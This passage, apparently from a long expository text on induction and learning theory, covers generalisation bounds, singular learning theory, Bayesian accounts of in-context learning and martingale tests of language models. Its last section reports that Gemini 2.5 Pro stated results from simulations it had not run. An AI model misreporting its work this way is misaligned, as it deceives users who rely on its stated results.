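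Let W be 1,000, w be 10 and D be 10, with each weight equal to −1, 0 or 1. Ignoring the first and last connections, the wide network has ten million weights, and copying fixes only 100,000 of them. The prior weight p of the narrow network's function is therefore at least 3^−100,000. That sounds negligible, but as with the bounds for weighted hypotheses, only its logarithm matters:

1. Suppose a function errs on at least a fraction ε of new cases. The chance that it fits n independent examples is at most e^−εn.
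2. The correct function always fits, so the networks that fit have a total prior weight of at least p.
3. The chance that a randomly chosen fitting network errs that often is therefore at most e^−εn / p.

If we set this chance equal to δ and solve for ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n

Here ln(1/p) is at most about 110,000, so 1.1 million examples are enough for an error of at most 10%. If we had treated every setting of the ten million weights as a separate hypothesis with equal prior probability, the same bound would have required 110 million examples.

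With real-valued weights this count fails, because the chance that a weight is exactly zero is itself zero. Madhow and Wang (2026) deal with this in *Deep lifts* by showing that networks whose weights are close to those of such a copy compute nearly the same function. Their bound on the error is proportional to

w d W D / n

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the narrow network's depth. The extra factor d appears because small changes in the weights can build up from layer to layer. The learner need not know w or d, and the bound holds for whichever small network gives the best value.

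Madhow and Wang call this learner the "dumbest possible" one. They show that networks can generalise without a sophisticated optimiser if the examples are drawn independently from one source and a small network approximates the truth. The second condition is a graded form of realisability, since the guarantee weakens as the network needed to approximate the truth gets larger.

They also allow an adversary to corrupt a fraction ε of the labels, which the sampled network must then fit. The error bound can then be reduced to about W × ε, again up to logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is uninformative once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for noisy data.

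### Singular learning theory

Networks that compute nearly the same function matter as well as those that compute exactly the same function. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the volume of parameter settings around a good solution that perform almost as well.

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both between −1 and 1. If the loss is u² + v², the weights with a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is u² alone, v can take any value, and these weights form a strip with an area of 0.04, over a hundred times larger. In general, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. This coefficient is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip.

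After n examples, the likelihood is small for any weights whose average loss exceeds the local minimum by much more than 1/n. The weights that keep a substantial share of the posterior therefore have a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ. The free energy of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of its prior weight multiplied by its average likelihood, so a region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. For large n it is approximately

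F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the best point in the region.

Suppose two solutions fit 10,000 examples equally well, with learning coefficients of 10 and 20. Their nL terms cancel, so their free energies differ by 10 × ln 10,000, or about 92. A Bayesian learner therefore favours the first solution by a factor of e^92, or about 10^40.

The more complex solution can overcome this with a slightly better fit. At 10,000 examples, its average loss must be lower by about 0.0092 nats. At a million, the λ term favours the simpler solution by 138 nats, but an average loss lower by 0.00014 nats is enough to cancel this. A Bayesian network may therefore favour a rough, simple solution at first and switch to a more accurate, complex one as the data accumulate.

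Watanabe also showed that, under certain conditions, the average loss of Bayesian prediction on new cases from the same source exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. In our example, this excess is 0.001 nats for one solution and 0.002 for the other, so a preference of 10^40 to 1 corresponds to a very small difference in expected performance on that source. The two solutions may behave quite differently on cases from other sources, and the formula does not determine which is right. If all the training emeralds come from before the switch, functions for green and grue can have the same L, and an architecture that represented grue more compactly would give it the lower λ.

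The formula describes Bayesian posteriors for large n and does not directly apply to SGD. The learning coefficient is also hard to calculate for a realistic network.

### Weight norm and program length

Many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with a small norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. Musat (2026) proves, in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, that for one kind of network the smallest norm that can compute a function f is closely tied to the length of the shortest program for it:

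(smallest norm)^p / δ^p ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The norm raised to the power p is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power p. Here δ is the smallest size a non-zero weight can have, and K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every non-zero weight has size δ, the left side is the number of non-zero weights.

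The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. The value of a weight with fixed precision can store only a few bits, but in a table with k rows and k columns, specifying the weight's column alone takes about log₂ k bits. A network with k non-zero weights therefore has a description of about k log₂ k bits, which a short program can use to simulate it. Conversely, Musat shows how to write any program into the pattern of zero and non-zero weights so that the network runs it. By this formula, a function whose shortest program has a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

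The theorem assumes that the network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. This transformer must apply the same block of layers repeatedly, have a memory that can grow without limit, and use weights of fixed precision. The theorem concerns the smallest norm that exists, and Musat says it does not cover the dynamics of training, which may never find this minimum.

The result also does not show that random weights amount to a universal prior. Musat considers ever larger networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network in the limit ever outputs anything. Mingard and colleagues had found a closer match between random weights and simplicity in networks without loops, so the match may depend on the architecture.

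Arthur Jacot has proved a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. According to Musat, Jacot gives upper and lower bounds that relate the smallest weight norm needed to approximate a function to the size of the smallest binary circuit that does so. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the result holds for a particular norm under certain assumptions, and that the optimisers used in practice may not minimise that norm.

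These results connect weight decay, which engineers control, with a quantity that theorists have long wanted learners to minimise. But the difficulty about universal machines applies here too. Musat's equivalence is asymptotic, so it doesn't account for any fixed number of extra bits, and one extra bit was enough to reverse a universal prior's prediction about emerald 101.

### The random-label experiment

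In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image-recognition data with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. After this experiment, why trained networks generalise at all became a pressing question.

| Labels | Error on training images | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | low | low |
| Random | low | high |

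The classical explanation of generalisation is that the learner chooses from a class of functions too small to fit every possible labelling of the data. SGD fitted the random labels, so this explanation fails even if the class includes only the functions SGD can reach. The explanation also allows for learners that accept a worse fit to get a simpler function. Zhang and colleagues switched off three common techniques that encourage this, including weight decay, and the networks still did well on the original labels.

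Label noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the labels contain enough random errors that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of cases. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of zero and an error of at least 10% on new cases. The gap is at least 10% however much data there is, so no theorem can show that it will shrink to zero.

Priors explain the two rows of the table better. With ten possible labels, n images have 10^n labellings, and the prior divides a total weight of 1 among them. A random labelling therefore has an expected weight of 10^−n. With this weight, the bound for random sampling limits the error to about ln 10, or 2.3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the original labelling has a weight of e^−0.05n, the same bound limits the error to about 5%. So the same learner and prior can have a strong guarantee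 for the original labels and none for random ones.

### The missing theorem

This explanation leaves open why the original labels have a high prior weight. The usual answer is that networks are biased towards simple functions, and that real data come from simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed its meaning here. In classical theory it describes a class of functions, and a theorem connects the size of the class to generalisation. In the new explanations it describes one function, in terms of its smoothness, weight norm or description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for these properties.

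The two kinds of simplicity don't always occur together. The classical guarantee holds for a small class of functions even if each function is very complicated. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which α can be chosen to match any pattern of labels. The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it, as "grue" shows.

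One could cite PAC-Bayes bounds as such theorems, since they apply to individual functions. Some researchers have used them to obtain informative guarantees for real networks by compressing the trained network and treating its compressed length as a measure of prior weight. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these bounds are tight only when functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem.

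That answer is right about explanation but can mislead about justification. The bound does not assume that the world is simple, and anyone who trains a network can observe how compressible it is. But the bound does not explain why a compressible function fitted the data.

It also gives simplicity no special status, since the theorem holds for any choice of prior weights. The same is true of a bound that Musat derives from the weight norm. So the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that calling a preference "Occam's razor" explains why it works.

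One possible explanation for why simple functions fit real data is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the claim that the world is simple hard to believe when stated so generally. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence for this claim, but we cannot then use it to explain that success without further support.

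The people who prepare the data may be part of the explanation. They decide what to photograph and which categories to use, and their choices may leave patterns that are easy to find. This is plausible for a curated set of labelled images, but less so for text from the internet, which nobody arranged for training.

A more modest approach is to look for the relevant facts in each field. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have characteristic statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that recur at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this kind of approach a retreat from a general principle of simplicity. The retreat is sensible, and the approach is close to Norton's material theory of induction.

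### Where simplicity helps and where it harms

If the right preference depends on the subject, a stronger preference for simplicity should help on some tasks and hurt on others. Damien Teney and colleagues found this when they changed a network's activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total into its output. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's group concluded that the common ReLU rule, which passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, is close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. A preference for smooth functions could cause errors on such tables. For example, if a bank refuses every applicant below an exact income, a function that changes gradually with income will give wrong answers near the cut-off.

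Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied larger models in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They strengthened or weakened the preference for simplicity in versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, by smoothing the activation functions or rescaling certain layers. They measured the preference by comparing the model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image with its sensitivity to fine detail. In one version, the ratio between the two rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as they increased the smoothing, while an earlier measure of simplicity stayed at about 0.31.

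Even within image classification, no single strength of preference for simplicity was best on every test. After further training on particular tasks, models with a stronger preference did better on images that differed from the training data, such as photographs in a wildlife-camera benchmark. A weaker preference made models better at resisting adversarial attacks, in which someone calculates tiny changes to an image to make the model misclassify it. But when the attacker used a different model to calculate the changes, models with a stronger preference resisted better.

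These are correlations across a limited set of models and tasks. They are also weaker evidence about architecture than the Boolean experiments, because CLIP had already been trained on a very large collection of images and captions before Chang and colleagues altered it. Its sensitivity to gradual changes may come as much from those images as from its architecture.

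## The prior set by training data

The effects of training data and architecture are hard to separate in a model like CLIP, but in simpler systems we can work out exactly what the data contribute. If a model learns perfectly to predict sequences from many different tasks, its prior at the start of a new sequence is the distribution of the training tasks.

### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

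Suppose an engineer trains a network on sequences of coin tosses. For each sequence, a program picks coin ν with probability w_ν and tosses it repeatedly. Each coin is a task. Before each toss, the network receives the results of the earlier tosses, but not the coin's identity, and outputs a probability of heads. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its average log loss.

Consider all the training sequences that begin with the same tosses, x, and suppose that heads comes next in a fraction q of them. The network has the same input each time, so it must give the same probability of heads, p. Its average loss on these tosses is

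−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore gives heads the probability with which it actually follows x in the training data.

A Bayesian agent would arrive at the same number. Sequences that begin with x make up a fraction ξ(x) = Σ w_ν × ν(x) of the training data, so

q = ξ(x followed by heads) / ξ(x)

This is the predictive probability of an agent that starts with the prior w_ν over coins and conditionalises on x. The network behaves as if it had this prior, though no one programmed a prior or Bayes's theorem into it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) credits the result to Ortega and colleagues (2019).

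Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the expected loss of any predictor ρ on a whole sequence as

loss of ρ = H(ξ) + KL(ξ ‖ ρ)

The entropy of the data, H(ξ), is the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ξ ‖ ρ) is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as the mixture ξ. To reach this minimum, the network must be able to represent the mixture, and training must find weights that do so.

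### A model trained on two kinds of coin

Let half the coins have a 0.2 chance of heads and the other half a 0.8 chance. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.512 with the second kind of coin and 0.008 with the first, so the ideal model acts as if it were 98.5% sure that the chance is 0.8. Its probability of a fourth head is

0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79

The table compares it with an ideal model trained on coins of every bias in equal proportions, which follows Laplace's rule.

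| Tosses so far | Trained on 0.2 and 0.8 | Trained on every bias |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 heads, 10 tails | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 52 heads, 48 tails | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 48 heads, 52 tails | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The two models are almost indistinguishable after three heads, but they differ sharply on a fair coin. The prediction of the model trained on every bias settles at 0.5. The other model predicts 0.5 only when heads and tails are level, and the next toss moves its prediction to 0.68 or 0.32. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 76% chance that its prediction is within 0.003 of either 0.2 or 0.8, and it keeps swinging between the two as the lead changes. While it is near either value, its average loss is about 1.32 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a model that always predicts 0.5.

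Further training on the same coins would not help, because the model already has the lowest possible training loss. It has the same problem as Ben, whose prior left out the true chance of heads. On a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, its prediction would settle at 0.8.

### Small errors and rare tasks

A real network only approximates the ideal model, and its errors may be largest on the sequences that matter least to its training loss. Only about 1.6 in 100 billion sequences of 100 tosses from the two kinds of coin contain exactly 50 heads. A network could make absurd predictions after such a sequence without noticeably affecting its average loss.

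Li and Teng prove how much this can matter. Suppose a network's expected loss on a whole sequence, however long, is within η bits of the minimum, and that a task has weight w in training. The total expected squared error on that task is then at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

With η = 0.1, this is about 1.3 for a task that makes up half of the training data and about 121 for one that makes up a thousandth. But the ideal model's total error on the rarer task would be at most 6.9.

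The term η/w reflects a real possible failure, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose one task always produces the same sequence, and only one training sequence in a thousand shares its opening. Li and Teng take a good predictor and replace its next 100 predictions after this opening with even odds. This adds at most 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 bits to the average loss, but it makes all 100 predictions useless on that task.

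If we average over tasks in their training proportions, the extra error is only of the order of η. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail badly on rare tasks. Li and Teng also consider a new mixture in which no task is more than C times as common as in training, where the error is of the order of log C + Cη. They see this as a reason to add synthetic examples of rare but important tasks to the training text. These additions may also affect a model's dispositions.

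### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to language models. They modelled documents as the output of a mixture of hidden Markov models, each of which moves at random between unseen states and produces words that depend on the current state. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer which of these processes is producing the document.

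A user's prompt then works like the opening of a document. Suppose the prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", and then a fourth review. The examples make it much more probable that the task is to label reviews, so the model supplies a label. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) summarise the proposal by saying that the model uses the examples to retrieve a task it learned in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of data. Other researchers have used the idea to choose better examples for prompts.

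This account explains how a few examples can have a large effect without any change to the weights, but it is less clear how it would explain success on a new task. If the prior covers only the training tasks, a model that conditionalises should handle an unfamiliar task as badly as our coin model handled a fair coin. Language is a poor place to test this because nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks.

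### The regression experiment

Raventós and colleagues used a problem in which they could count the tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The model saw up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise, and had to predict the sum for the next eight numbers. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution, trained the model only on those, and then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

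They compared the model, a small transformer, with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor gives equal prior probability to each training task and none to any other. It has the lowest possible training loss. The generalising predictor uses the whole normal distribution as its prior. Here that amounts to ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while penalising large weights.

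With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it did much better on new ones than the memorising predictor, and eventually about as well as ridge regression.

Most surprisingly, giving the model more sequences for each task, without adding new tasks, could make it more like ridge regression and less like the memorising predictor. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra sequences pushed the model towards memorising, as one would expect. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that point, the extra sequences made the model better at tasks it had never seen, even though memorising would have given it a lower training loss.

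Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had just memorised the training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. It also had no fixed bias towards ridge regression. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, it learned the best predictor for that distribution.

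The number of tasks needed was also modest. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially.

Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. They are right if the prior has to be confined to those tasks. But the new tasks that the model solved were new only in a limited sense, since they were all linear and came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. The model generalised from a sample of tasks to the rest of the distribution, which is itself an inductive inference. The no-free-lunch theorem for meta-learning implies that the training tasks alone could not have determined this generalisation, so it must depend partly on the training procedure's prior.

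### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose an account of that contribution. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem: regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. In the urn problem, each task is an urn with its own proportions of, say, eight types of ball. The memorising predictor compares the draws with every urn used in training. The generalising predictor gives type j a probability of

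(n_j + 1) / (n + 8)

after n draws of which n_j were of that type. This is Laplace's rule for eight outcomes.

On all three problems, the transformers behaved mostly like one predictor or the other. They were closer to the generalising predictor when there were many tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, they often generalised early in training and memorised later, a pattern researchers call transient generalisation.

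Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns by a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so its complexity grows with their number. They treat training as if it were Bayesian updating between the two predictors, with

log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformers' behaviour. The complexity term acts as a prior that favours the simpler predictor, while the loss term acts as evidence and grows with training, though more slowly than the number of steps.

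The switch to memorising should come when the two terms are equal. If α were 1/2, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the number of steps needed, and so would halving the advantage in loss. Adding tasks increases the complexity term, because the memorising predictor has more to store, and reduces the advantage in loss, because its predictions become more like those of the generalising predictor. With enough tasks, the switch might never come in practice.

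After fitting the formula's three constants on each problem, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs very accurately, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. In the regression problem, the formula explained 97% of the variation on average. They found that networks with wider layers memorised more, which the formula represents as a weaker penalty on complexity.

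This is strong evidence that the transformers' behaviour lies between the two predictors. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' measure of complexity, since they assumed its form and then adjusted β to fit. They tested the fit only on sequences from training tasks. They also say it is a crucial limitation that they assume a simple link between a program's length and how easily a transformer can implement it.

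They also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many tasks. In their urn experiments, even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, so what looks like a permanent change might partly reflect when training stopped. But Raventós and colleagues trained smaller models four times as long on regression and found no change in the threshold. These results don't settle what would happen with unlimited training.

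If Wurgaft and colleagues are broadly right, the two priors of a learned agent are connected. A preference for simplicity in the training procedure helps to decide whether the trained model's prior covers only the tasks it has seen or also others from the same source. Generalising can then be the Bayesian response to the training data as a whole, even though it isn't the best way to predict the training tasks. (Whether trained models update consistently on the evidence in a prompt is a further question, which researchers investigate with martingale tests.)

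### A generalisation theorem for in-context learning

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a guarantee for a finite amount of training. In their setting, each prompt begins with a random choice of one of T types of task, such as linear functions, and then of a particular function of that type. The prompt consists of independent inputs and the function's outputs with noise added. Training and test prompts come from the same process. A model's expected squared error then has two parts:

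error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and those of the ideal Bayesian predictor. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal predictor makes, because a few examples do not fully determine the function. Better training can reduce only the Bayes gap, and more examples in the prompt reduce the posterior variance.

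For N training prompts with p examples each, the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network learns, d is the number of input values plus one, and s, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the ideal predictions change with the prompt. With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink as (pN)^(−2s/(d+2s)). For five input values and s = 1, the exponent is −1/4, so halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as much data.

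The theorem assumes that the functions and inputs are bounded, that the ideal predictions are smooth, and that training finds the network with the lowest training loss. It also assumes a simplified transformer that gives every example in the prompt equal weight and so ignores their order. The ideal predictor ignores order too, because the examples are exchangeable once the function is fixed. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound does not cover a standard transformer, though they found similar trends in experiments with one.

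A companion theorem shows that the posterior variance, the error due to not knowing the type of task, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This holds if each new example tends to favour the true type over every other type. In one experiment with three types, the ideal predictor gave the wrong types a total probability of about 7% after three examples and 0.1% after five. With five times as much noise, the figures were 9% and 0.5%.

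This bound includes the factor (1 − a)/a, where a is the true type's share of the training prompts. The factor is 1 for a type that makes up half the prompts and 999 for one that makes up a thousandth, so a model may need more examples to recognise a rare type. The factor grows without limit as a approaches zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a type of task that never appeared in training.

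Wakayama and Suzuki also bound the Bayes gap when the inputs change but the distribution of tasks stays the same. The gap then grows at most in proportion to a measure of the distance between the old and new prompts. This covers a regression model that meets larger numbers than it saw in training, for example, but not one that meets a new kind of function.

How well a model handles tasks outside the training distribution depends on the case. The ideal predictor will often settle on the most similar task in that distribution, as the coin model does with a 0.7 chance of heads. A real network may do better, as the transformers in the regression experiment did on unseen weights, or worse, since its training loss barely constrains how it handles unfamiliar prompts. The theorem therefore assumes a fixed source, as the bounds for a spam filter do, but here the source supplies tasks as well as examples.

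### Networks trained on random programs

Training on as many kinds of tasks as possible leaves fewer tasks unfamiliar. If a perfectly trained model's prior is the distribution of its training tasks, a model trained on the output of random programs should acquire Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time.

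A computer cannot generate exactly the right training data, because there are infinitely many programs, some never stop, and some outputs never end. The researchers therefore limit the length of the programs, the number of steps each can run and the length of its output. They prove that predictions based on such data approach Solomonoff's as the limits and the amount of data grow. The proof assumes that the network can represent those predictions and that training can find them, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic.

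Most random programs do nothing interesting. The researchers made some instructions more likely than others, which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting prior is still universal, much as Sterkenburg showed for programs chosen by tossing a biased coin. But its predictions at any finite stage depend on the programming language, just as those of Solomonoff's prior depend on the universal machine.

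Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other tasks. The clearest test used sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. A known algorithm makes the best possible predictions for these sequences, and the largest transformer and LSTM matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. The LSTMs also did well on sequences four times as long.

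This shows that a network can learn to average over a very large class of hypotheses, but the class is much narrower than Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, so there is no comparable standard for checking a network trained on general programs. With the limits in place, any pattern that takes too long to compute is missing from the training data. And since a trained network is itself a computable predictor, Putnam's method produces a computable sequence that defeats it. (A program for that sequence would have to contain or reconstruct the network, so the sequence might not be simple.)

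Li and Teng's theorem shows how hard it would be to guarantee the full breadth of Solomonoff's prior by reducing the average loss. Under that prior, a process with a complexity of K bits has a weight of about 2^−K, so the error bound for an approximate predictor includes a term of the order of

η × 2^K

If a network is within 0.01 bits of the minimum loss, this term is about 10,000 for a process with a complexity of 20 bits, whereas Solomonoff's bound is of the order of 20. For a complexity of 100 bits, the term is about 10^28. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many computable processes. They do not show that trained networks make such errors, but a low average loss doesn't rule them out.

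Ebtekar and colleagues think there is preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. That may fairly describe how these systems perform on common kinds of data, but they would still lack Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable process.

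## Do trained models update by conditionalisation?

A network with the lowest possible training loss would predict as a Bayesian agent does, but real networks only come close. We can't easily check how close a language model comes, because nobody knows its prior. Inferring the prior from the model's predictions doesn't help, since any rule for predicting the next toss matches conditionalisation from *some* prior, as we saw with the counter-inductive ravens.

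Researchers therefore test whether models conditionalise from an exchangeable prior, which gives a sequence of observations the same probability in any order. If a prompt lists independent tosses of a coin, the model's prior for them should be exchangeable, because their order should not matter. Conditionalising from an exchangeable prior has two consequences that we can check without knowing anything else about the prior.

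### Two tests on a few tosses

The first test is to reorder the examples. An agent with an exchangeable prior gives the same probability of heads after HHT, HTH or THH. Under Laplace's rule, this probability is 3/5.

In the second test, the model generates the next toss itself, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. The new prediction will usually differ from the old one, but the average of the possible new predictions, weighted by the model's own probabilities, should equal the old one. After HHT, Laplace's rule gives heads 3/5. Another head would raise this to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6, and

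3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

A toss that the model generates gives no new information about the coin, so it should not move the prediction in a foreseeable direction, a requirement called the martingale property.

A model can pass the second test and fail the first. *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2004) gives an urn as an example. Suppose the urn starts with one ball marked H and one marked T. We put each drawn ball back and add more of the same kind, one after the first draw and two after the second.

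| Draws so far | Laplace's rule | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| H | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| H, average after one more draw | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| HT | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| TH | 1/2 | 3/5 |

After H, the urn's next prediction is 4/5 with probability 2/3 and 2/5 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3. So the martingale property holds, but the second draw affects the prediction more than the first.

With two outcomes, the martingale property makes HT and TH equally probable as the next two results. The order test requires later predictions to be the same after HT as after TH. A model that passes both tests at every stage has an exchangeable prior.

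### The first tests of language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the first systematic test of the martingale property in language models. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the martingale property fails, the model's forecast for patient 51 may differ from its forecast for patient 100, although nothing distinguishes the two patients.

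Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 tosses of a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads and then generated either 25 or 100 more. They compared the model's average behaviour with the range expected of a Bayesian agent that starts from Laplace's uniform prior over the chance of heads. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range. The main exception was GPT-4, on two of the three coins. Over 100 generated tosses, more models fell outside it.

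The models failed more clearly on other data. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property within 50 generated numbers. With invented patient records written in words, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian reference. As the number of real coin tosses grew, the uncertainty about the coin implied by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than it should have.

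The failures over long runs are the weakest part of this evidence. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of going astray at each step builds up. If the chance is 1% per toss, a model has a 22% chance of going astray within 25 tosses and 63% within 100. They therefore concentrated on short runs and removed outliers, so the bell-curve results are stronger evidence. All six models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

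### The cost of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction from an exchangeable prior. They ask how much extra log loss the failures cost, compared with a Bayesian reference that generates the data, and they split this excess into two parts:

average excess over orders = excess of the averaged prediction + cost of order

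The averaged prediction is the mean of the model's predictions after each possible ordering of the same examples. The penalty for depending on order is never negative, and it is zero if order makes no difference.

In the urn example, with Laplace's rule as the reference, the urn predicts 2/5 or 3/5 after one H and one T, depending on the order. Laplace's rule predicts 1/2. The average of the urn's two predictions is also 1/2, so that average has zero excess. The urn's whole excess of 0.029 bits therefore comes from its sensitivity to order.

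Chlon and colleagues measured the excess for two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, after mixing 1% of even odds into the models' predictions. After 256 tosses, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller version and 0.011 for the larger. For a fair coin, giving heads a probability of 0.58 produces an excess of 0.020 bits. That is small, but it is more than the roughly 0.003 bits per toss that the Bayesian agent itself loses by then because it doesn't know the coin's exact bias. Averaging the smaller model's predictions over different orders of the tosses brought it much closer to the reference, to about 0.002 bits on a related measure.

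Sensitivity to the order of evidence can increase prediction loss more in practical tasks than on coin tosses. When Chlon and colleagues shuffled the passages of evidence supplied with factual questions, averaging over orders reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token (a word or part of one) for Qwen, but by only about 0.014 for Llama 3.1. The method therefore measures the effect for a particular model and task, and the result for coin tosses is a poor guide to other cases.

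### Stabilising a drifting belief

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same failure in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer one question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and recorded its exact probabilities for the options each time. On a common-sense test, Llama 3.1's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled.

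A model's predictions can settle and still be inaccurate. Llama chose the right option for 78% of the common-sense questions when asked directly, but for only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the frequencies in its repeated answers. They found two ways to reduce the drift. The first is to ask the question several times separately and put those answers in the prompt as seeds. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78%. The second is to train the model further, using its average prediction a few answers ahead as the target for its earlier predictions.

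The training reduced the drift substantially, and combining it with seeds reduced it further. Accuracy on the common-sense questions stayed at 77–78%, while the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.107 for direct questions to 0.067 with training and five seeds. On school science questions, however, training with one seed raised the gap from 0.125 to 0.194. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not ensure good calibration. For example, a model that always answered "A" with certainty would have the property however often it was wrong.

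### Calculating with Bayes's theorem

Newer models can also work through a problem before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models eight invented classes of protein, a prior over them, and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. All five models they tested departed substantially from Bayes's theorem when answering without reasoning. The three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answers when they used it.

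In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but reported results from simulations it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its results matched the reference.

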